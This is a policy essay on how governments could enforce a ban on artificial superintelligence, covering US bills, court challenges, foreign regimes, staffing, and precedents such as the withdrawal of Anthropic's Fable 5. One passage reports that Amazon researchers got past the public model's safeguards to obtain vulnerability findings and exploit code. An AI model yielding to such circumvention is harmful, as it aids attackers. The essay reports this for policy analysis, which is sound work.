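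The Sanders-Casar bill would control a model from the planning stage. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide, they would also need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and the department could inspect powerful models before release. If the department found a dangerous system, it could order the owner to disconnect the system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

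These orders differ in what they risk and what they achieve. The owner can reverse a disconnection in minutes, so officials could reasonably order one on weak evidence and withdraw the order if they were wrong. Making a system inoperative is more drastic, and it works only if officials find every copy of the weights. Engineers ordered to modify a model often do not know, at present, how to remove an ability so thoroughly that nobody can revive it.

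The bill's prohibition also extends beyond the laboratories. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report by a Hong Kong news site, the bill also forbids owning or funding ASI, and applies the same prohibition to systems that show the "precursor" traits. A bank could therefore commit an offence by lending to a developer.

Individuals would in some cases face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tom's Guide reports that this would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law. Other employees would be banned from the industry for ten years, according to HK01. This division is sensible because junior engineers seldom know the full scale of a project, and they are the most likely to report it if they don't expect to go to prison themselves.

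Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is milder than the main one. Since 2004 the Atomic Energy Act has set a minimum of 25 years for making a nuclear weapon without authority, although helping a foreign terrorist group's weapons programme carries a maximum of 20.

A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets and intellectual property. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this would force a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Federal judges can already order the dissolution of an enterprise under the main law against organised crime, provided they protect the rights of innocent people, even though American companies get their charters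 from states, usually Delaware.

Dissolution on its own would do little to contain a dangerous model. When a company closes, a liquidator normally sells its assets to pay the creditors, and the most valuable asset might be the model's weights, so forfeiture of the weights would have to come before the sale. Staff could also take their knowledge of how to build the system to another employer, unless the industry ban covered them.

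Closing a company is also very hard to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, almost nothing remained of the firm. Judges and prosecutors remember that case, and they would probably hesitate to close a company the size of Google because of what one subsidiary did. The threat is therefore more believable against a start-up than against the firms with the most chips.

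### How a ban would fare in court

Developers would probably begin a legal challenge with the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code because programmers write code and read each other's code. Requiring official approval before anyone may release a model also resembles prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which American judges distrust more than punishment afterwards.

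The government would answer that it was regulating what a system does, regardless of what anyone might express by building it. Another appeals court accepted this sort of argument in 2001, when it upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code, since nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the author meant. Whether a model's outputs are speech is a harder question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, but no higher court has settled the issue. Even if outputs are speech, the Supreme Court has given national security great weight. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld a law that would close TikTok, which had some 170 million American users, unless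 its Chinese owner sold it.

So a ban on training would probably survive this challenge. A ban on publishing research, like the one MIRI's treaty requires, is less likely to survive, because a paper explaining a better training method is ordinary scientific speech. The nearest precedent is discouraging for the government. In 1979 a judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

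Property claims would be the most expensive for the government. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court has applied this to trade secrets and to raisins that farmers had to hand over under a price-support scheme. A company ordered to destroy its weights could argue that it had lost their entire value. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill's sponsors say that AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

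However, the Court ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that a state could ban alcohol without paying a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value. Chips and buildings would still have many lawful uses under an ASI ban. Owners also get no compensation for property that a court confiscates for a crime. The companies' claim is strongest for models they had lawfully built before the ban took effect. Even if they won, they would normally receive money and the ban would stay in force, because judges do not usually block a taking if the owner can sue for payment. Congress could lower the risk by setting aside money to compensate the owners of existing models, which would also give them a reason to declare those models.

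A defendant arguing vagueness would attack the definition of ASI. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. A judge deciding whether a model exceeds human ability "across most domains" would similarly have to imagine the domains and the human. The government could reply that courts tolerate looser wording in rules for businesses, which can ask the regulator what a rule means before they act, and that the bill's approval process lets developers do this. It could also argue that the law punishes only culpable conduct, but a recklessness requirement helps less when the defendant cannot tell what risk she was supposed to notice. The pause at 10^25 operations should survive because anyone can calculate whether a model reaches that threshold. The permanent ban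 on ASI could well fail in its first criminal case unless the department has defined the domains in advance.

The department's own powers would be challenged in court too. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a court could substitute its own interpretation of "most domains" for the department's. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court used against climate rules in 2022, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A ban imposed under an old trade or defence law would face this objection. A new statute that names ASI and creates a department to prohibit it would avoid the objection, because Congress would have made the major decision itself. Congress may also let the department set the annual threshold if it provides a principle to guide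 the choice. The Court confirmed in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies, that it still accepts this kind of delegation.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the financial regulator could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The new department could probably still revoke an authorisation by itself, but it would be safer, though slower, to seek large fines in an ordinary court.

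The Fourth Amendment also generally requires government inspectors to get a warrant before entering business premises against the owner's will. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four it had recognised: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. AI might join them after some years of licensing. Until then, the department could ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires a neutral inspection plan but not evidence of a crime. The delay would matter more for model weights, which somebody could copy and take away in the meantime, than for the machines in a large data centre.

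None of these rulings can make a president enforce a law he dislikes. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay during 2025 while he arranged a sale. App stores kept offering TikTok although they risked enormous fines under the law. A president could refuse to enforce an ASI ban in the same way. The Sanders-Casar pause ends once the new department has rules and a review process, so a president who favoured development could also shorten it by appointing a secretary to write weak rules quickly.

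### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but lawmakers designed it mainly to regulate products. The original text prohibits eight uses of AI, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and software that infers employees' emotions at work. None of these prohibitions depends on how capable a system is. The European Parliament and the member governments would have to amend the Act to add ASI, and the European Commission could only propose the change.

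The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict sales of the model or withdraw the model from the European market.

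A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a prohibited practice, the ceiling is 7 per cent or €35 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for defying the Commission over a model, or €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer yet. It has had the power for only a few months and must hear the company's side first. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

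The Act's main weakness for this purpose is that it excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Commission could keep ASI off sale in Europe, but it would have little power over a company that trained the system there and kept it in the laboratory.

The British bill would cover that stage through its rules on precursors, which would let ministers impose precautions on a developer. Ministers would also have an easier time in court than their American counterparts, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. Owners might still expect compensation. After the Dunblane school shooting in 1996, Parliament banned most handguns and the government paid the owners roughly £90 million.

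If the bill fails, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when something threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations can order property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. This might be enough to shut down a system that had already escaped control, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban. The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones, and breaking them carries at most three months in prison, which would do little to deter a company that stood to lose billions.

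China has required approval for many public AI services since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024. Officially this is a filing procedure, but it works much like a licence because a service cannot lawfully open to the public without it. The regulator can also order a provider to suspend its service. As in Europe, the rules do not cover systems that a company or university develops without offering them to the public.

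The Chinese government's power extends beyond these rules. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant then had to reorganise its business under their supervision, and no court blocked the regulators. Beijing could probably stop a Chinese laboratory faster than Washington could stop an American one, but foreigners would find it harder to tell whether it had done so.

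### What a voluntary accord cannot do

The American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

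In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judged the accord by that committee's standard. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American companies and may allow a risky deal if the buyer signs an agreement to reduce the danger. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

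To be effective, an agreement has to change what companies do. The accord states that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The former official points out that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove such a statement false. The wording also makes compliance impossible to verify, since a company that adopts no controls may still believe that it should. The signatories promise that they "will" meet regularly to set standards, which an outsider could check, but meeting does not limit the models they train.

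Monitoring requires an outsider with a right to see what happens inside the company, but President Trump spoke of "a tremendous self-policing aspect". He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. By contrast, CFIUS fined T-Mobile $60 million in 2024 for breaching its agreement, and the president can block or unwind a deal if the buyer will not accept terms. Companies sign CFIUS agreements because the government can refuse them something they want, whereas the accord's signatories could carry on training whether they signed or not.

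The White House can obtain voluntary promises in weeks, and they can have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking a public promise as deception. But this works only if the company has promised something definite, so the accord's cautious wording makes enforcement harder here too.

A binding law can be much milder than a ban. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a federal bill under which developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and obey a safety framework, and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

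Trahan's draft does far better than the accord on the CFIUS test, because a court can order a company to do what it "must" do under the draft. Its auditors may be a weak point, because the developer would choose and pay them, and they would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Their main reason to be strict would be the fear of losing their licence. The draft would not prohibit ASI, and for three years it would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, so a state that wanted its own development ban would have to wait.

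### Inspectors, technical staff and money

Legislators disagree about who should do the work. Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Secretary of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI, and an earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have placed a review office in the Commerce Department. The Energy Department has the advantage of running nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers and staff with security clearances. A new department would have a clearer mission but would take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. Until a new AI department opened, the Justice or Commerce Department would have to check whether companies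 were observing the pause.

A new body would also face diplomatic resistance. All the G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles at the start of September 2026, according to the news site Forkast. The principles advise governments to use existing regulators for each sector instead of creating ones specific to AI. They would not stop Congress or Parliament from creating a new body, but opponents will quote them.

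Existing AI bodies are small. CAISI has about $10 million a year, and the European Commission's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, who also handle research funding and industrial policy. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had about $191 million in 2024 to police American technology of every kind worldwide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is closer to what a ban would need, with roughly $950 million and 2,900 staff in 2024 to oversee 94 power reactors and thousands of users of radioactive material. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at nearly every nuclear power plant.

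A similar presence at the largest AI data centres would be affordable. Suppose two inspectors are on duty day and night at each of 20 sites. Filling one post for 168 hours a week takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so the 40 posts need about 200 inspectors. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year. That is six times CAISI's present budget, but it fits within the $100 million a year that Trahan's draft would authorise for 2027 to 2029, leaving $40 million for testing models. The $60 million would not cover investigators to look for undeclared sites.

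Hiring inspectors would be harder than funding their posts. Inspectors need to read training logs to tell what the machines are doing, and the people who can do that already work for the companies or could. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, while the leading laboratories offer experienced researchers several times that. The Trahan draft would let CAISI pay technical experts above the scale and charge fees to auditors and large developers. Fees protect an agency from a hostile budget committee, but they also make it depend on the companies it supervises, and a successful ban would reduce that income.

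A shortage of staff would show first in the department's routine work. It would take months to answer a developer's plan, or approve models on the basis of the developer's own tests. Its technical posts would stay vacant while its former inspectors went to work for companies. If the department ordered a shutdown, a judge would want to hear the reasons from someone who had examined the system. If the only expert in court worked for the defendant, the judge might overturn the order within days.

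## Making firms and users comply

No government has yet had to enforce a lasting ban on AI development, but several have ordered an AI service or a computing industry to stop. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both worldwide the same evening. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian visitors within a day, though some soon got around the block. China outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but by the end of that year the country again had about a fifth of the world's mining capacity.

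### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the public version's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

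The government seems to have asked before it gave an order. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if Amazon's findings changed officials' minds.

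On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details of the danger. It still obeyed, and because it could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, it cut off everyone.

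One letter to Anthropic led other firms to remove Fable 5 from their products in under six hours, on a Friday night. Anthropic posted notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to the outage log in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26, Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, announced that it was revoking access in every region at Anthropic's request (IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has the text). By 11:04, the document-editing app Notion had removed Fable 5 from its product, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

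The legal basis was weaker than this speed might suggest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two export-control provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans, and the law firm found no precedent for applying these provisions so broadly.

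It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The Commerce Department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user gets answers but never receives the weights. The government could reply that a rival who asks enough questions can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access eventually amounts to a transfer. The essay argues against this because the export rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a patient engineer could partly reconstruct the code from the program. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's legal authority was plausible, though he thought the facts were unclear.

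Anthropic had already sued over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, with mixed results, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But it called the export order a misunderstanding and obeyed it while negotiating. It had good reasons to comply, since export violations can bring long prison terms and the company had confidentially filed to list its shares. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The order ended so soon that it hardly mattered whether a judge would eventually have found it unlawful.

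Officials moved quickly partly because they did not wait for other agencies to formally review the action. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no such review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Four House members had already questioned this in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They cited a clause they read as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department controls an emerging technology. A permanent ban would give courts plenty of time to settle such questions.

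### The terms on which the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

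In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, as Baran reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The promises are about as loosely worded as those in the White House accord, but the government had just shown that it could restrict access to the company's models.

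Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic went further than Lutnick's terms in some respects, offering government testers early access to powerful new models and a share of its computing capacity.

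OpenAI agreed to restrict a model without being ordered to. At the White House's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had a strong incentive to agree, because its closest rival had just lost its best product overnight.

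All of this concerned access to finished models. Anthropic could have kept training a successor during the 18 days, and its American employees could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 in the office. It also kept selling its other models. The order showed that the government can stop deployment quickly, at least when the developer expects to be allowed to resume it, but did not test whether a company would abandon a training run.

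It is also unclear whether the order removed the ability that had worried officials. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and says that several less capable ones could also find them, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to Freifeld. The House members asked Lutnick whether models still in public use had the same capability. If they did, withdrawing the product had done little to reduce the danger.

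### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault at the company had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. It could fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors on 31 March. It reopened the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data.

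The Garante's order depended on users' location, which a website can usually estimate from their internet address, so OpenAI could block Italy and keep serving other countries. Lutnick's order depended on nationality, which an internet address does not reveal, so it took the whole service offline. The Italian order did less damage to users elsewhere, but it left ChatGPT running abroad, and Italians had a strong incentive to try to reach it there.

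Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tried to measure how Italian users reacted to the ChatGPT ban. They collected hourly data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They then subtracted the change in the other users' output after the ban from the change in the Italians' output over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a slow week across Europe. It assumes that the two groups' output would have moved in parallel without the ban.

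The Italians' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. To find out whether people were getting around the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on Google searches and the use of an anonymity network. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Italy's figures before the ban. The use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly in Italy compared with the synthetic one. The economists conclude that users adapted swiftly and that the effort of adapting briefly disrupted their work.

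The 50 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful. ChatGPT was four months old, and professional programmers are unlikely to have needed it for half of their output already. Two days is also a very short time to measure work as irregular as programming. In a larger 2024 study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, the same economists found a more mixed effect. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more for a while, and experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

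The evidence of circumvention is more believable, but it does not show how many people evaded the block. The search and network figures cover Italy as a whole, so they do not show whether the programmers whose output recovered were using circumvention tools. Some may have switched to another AI product or gone back to working as they had the year before. The first study is also dated 20 April, eight days before ChatGPT returned, so it could not cover the whole block.

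This kind of evasion would weaken a national ban on deploying AI, but it matters less for a ban on developing ASI. An Italian who got through to ChatGPT was using a model that OpenAI had already built and was running on its own machines. A development ban has to be enforced against whoever runs the training computers.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's action against Bitcoin mining is a better test of that, because it targeted the operators of the machines and had no end date. Miners use specialised computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer receives new bitcoins. The usual measure of mining capacity is the hashrate, the network's total guessing speed. A committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown in May 2021, provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and in September the central authorities confirmed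 the ban nationwide.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at Cambridge University, estimates each country's share of the hashrate. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share had already fallen from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, before the crackdown, so the ban did not cause all of the industry's retreat. The table gives the centre's figures before the ban, just after it and some months later. The second column of numbers, calculated from the first, shows what each share would have been if every Chinese machine had shut down and nobody else had added or moved any.

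| Share of world hashrate (%) | April 2021 | April, without China | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 31.1 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 4.7 |

The American share more than doubled between April and August, which Rauchs presented as a result of the crackdown. Most of the increase came from China dropping out of the total, which would have raised the American share to 31 per cent by itself. Only the last four points or so required new or relocated machines. In its first two months, the ban mostly switched capacity off, at least according to the recorded figures.

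Those figures should be read with caution because the centre relies on mining pools, in which miners combine their capacity and share the proceeds, to report where their members appear to be. Miners who disguise their location are counted in the wrong country. China's recorded share dropped to zero in July and returned to about a fifth by the end of the year. According to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, the data suggest that miners hid their locations until they thought it safe to stop. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* also attributes the 21 per cent to covert operations.

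China's share probably never fell to zero, and some of the machines that "returned" may have been running there all along. If so, the ban was less effective in the summer of 2021 than it appeared, but it also weakened less afterwards. Either way, the state cut China's share by more than half in under a year, and a fifth of a worldwide industry was operating illegally in a country whose police face few legal restraints.

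Later estimates come from other organisations and are rougher. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, which tracks the mining industry, had put China's share of the world's hashrate at about 14 per cent in October. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The world's hashrate had grown more than fivefold since April 2021, so even a 14 per cent share was more mining capacity than China had before the ban, although newer machines need far less electricity for the same work.

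Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than frontier AI training. Each mining machine works almost independently, so an owner can scatter a few hundred across several buildings and start earning from the first day. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, which favours one big site, and the run earns nothing until it has produced a usable model. A developer could not easily build a frontier model in small, scattered units of the kind that covert miners could survive on, though better algorithms would gradually make this easier.

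### Hosted and open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 so quickly because customers never had a copy of its weights. Each request went to a data centre, where Anthropic's software passed it to the model and sent back the reply. To end the service, engineers only had to stop passing requests to the model. Amazon and Notion offered Fable 5 under their own names, but neither could continue without Anthropic's permission.

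People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on their own chips whatever happens to its developer. A government can order the developer to take down the download page and other websites to remove their copies, which would slow new users down. To remove the copies already downloaded, it would have to find everyone who has one and either persuade them to delete it or search for it. The developer cannot disable these copies with an update, and it usually does not know who has them.

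Quite small organisations could obtain the hardware to run a large model. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, a model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so seven chips can hold the model, and a standard server has eight. MIRI's draft treaty would leave twice as many chips as that server has unmonitored, so it would do little to stop somebody running a large model that already existed.

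How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. The gap may have changed in the year since, and Epoch measured it with an index of benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of models whose developers optimised them for well-known tests. In Anthropic's tests in June, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, matched Fable 5 in the one attack demonstration, but so did Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The task was evidently easy, so the result is almost no evidence of how Kimi would compare on hard ones.

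If open models lag by about three months, people could download something similar about three months after a leading hosted model was withdrawn. Lutnick's order fell well within that period. A permanent withdrawal would outlast it, so people would get a similar model unless the developers of open models also stopped. The lag might lengthen under a ban, because some of these developers train their models by distillation from closed ones and would have nothing new to copy. Nobody has measured how much they depend on distillation.

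Before release, an open-weight model is as easy to control as any other. A single company trains it, on its own or rented chips, and a government can forbid that company to publish the file. Once the file is published, the government can no longer control it, so a state that wanted to keep dangerous models out of circulation would have to act before release, based on tests or forecasts. Many leading open models come from developers in China, where a British or American order has no force.

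### Who controls the machines

The three cases mostly fit the pattern that large companies obey and small operators evade, but they also show that a company's size is only part of the explanation. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and these dispersed users had no way around the order because nobody was still running the model for customers. In Italy the company was just as easy to identify and just as obedient, but its machines kept running for users outside Italy. The number of users mattered much less than whether the order reached all the machines that served them.

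A company with a well-known address is easy to find, but it may still refuse to obey. If the administration's account is right, Anthropic refused a request to pause, then complied with an order no more than a few days later. The model was the same, and the main change was the threat of punishment.

The threat of a fine is much weaker against many small operators. Suppose officials can inspect 1,000 of 50,000 suspected sites a year. An illegal site then has a 2 per cent chance of a visit, and the fine would have to exceed 50 times the site's annual profit before breaking the law lost money on average. Few small operators could pay that, so the state has to threaten prison or find a way to target its inspections. If there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials can watch them all, and even a modest penalty becomes a credible threat.

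A serious weakness in this comparison is that the two companies that obeyed faced temporary orders and could negotiate their way back, while the miners who hid faced a permanent ban. The ban's permanence could explain the difference in compliance as well as size does. One piece of evidence favours size as the explanation. Within days of the State Council's announcement in May 2021, Reuters reported that some sizeable mining businesses, including HashCow and BTC.TOP, were suspending all or part of their operations in China. They were among the operators with the most to lose, but they were also the ones officials knew by name.

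Even so, those businesses could move their machines and trade abroad, but under a worldwide ban on ASI, a company founded to build it could not legally do so anywhere. Such a company would have much more reason than Anthropic had to fight in court, delay, or continue in secret, and none of the three cases shows how it would behave. Its investors and staff might persuade it to sell ordinary AI services instead. Permission to sell those services is probably the strongest inducement a government can offer, and a law that also banned them would remove it.

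### Signs that compliance is failing

A regulator can time a company's response to a shutdown order. Anthropic has set a benchmark of about three and a half hours for a hosted model, so a developer that needed weeks would have to explain why its case was technically harder. Officials can also try to buy the model from resellers, and check whether it is still available in countries the order was meant to cover.

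An order that names specific models is hard to apply to renamed versions. Lutnick's June order applied to two named models, so a company could have released a slightly retrained version under another name and argued that it needed no licence. His later terms covered "future models", which suggests that officials had noticed the problem. If the regulator had to write a new letter for every release, the ban would fail even if the developer obeyed each order.

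A rise in circumvention by users, like the one in Italy, could appear within days. It would show that people wanted the service, but not how many reached it. Officials should be wary if a dispersed industry's recorded activity suddenly falls to zero, as China's Bitcoin mining did in July 2021. A slower, partial decline would have been more believable.

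## Stopping the investment that pays for development

Frontier AI attracts so much money that many people doubt any ban on ASI could last. A developer might decide that the potential gains outweighed the penalty. Investors might persuade legislators to repeal the ban or fill it with exceptions, or they might move their money to a country without one. The evidence supports some of these fears much better than others.

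### How much money is involved

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' own forecasts each quarter. In January the forecast total was about $640 billion. The four spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks their spending could reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which only $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

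These companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. In January, *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), predicted that AI firms would have to rely more on debt. By the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta were all spending more cash than they generated. The largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, have raised more than $300 billion in bonds this year, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. That equals about two-fifths of the four companies' planned capital spending, but it is only a rough guide to the share financed by debt, because the bond figure leaves out leases and guarantees and may not cover exactly the same companies.

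Borrowing for AI has also become a large part of the bond market. The US Federal Reserve found that debt tied to advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October, according to Schroeder (2026) in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey*. This debt made up nearly a third of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 per cent three years earlier.

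Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares in October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, mostly from revaluing financial instruments as the company's value rose. Its operating loss was $693 million.

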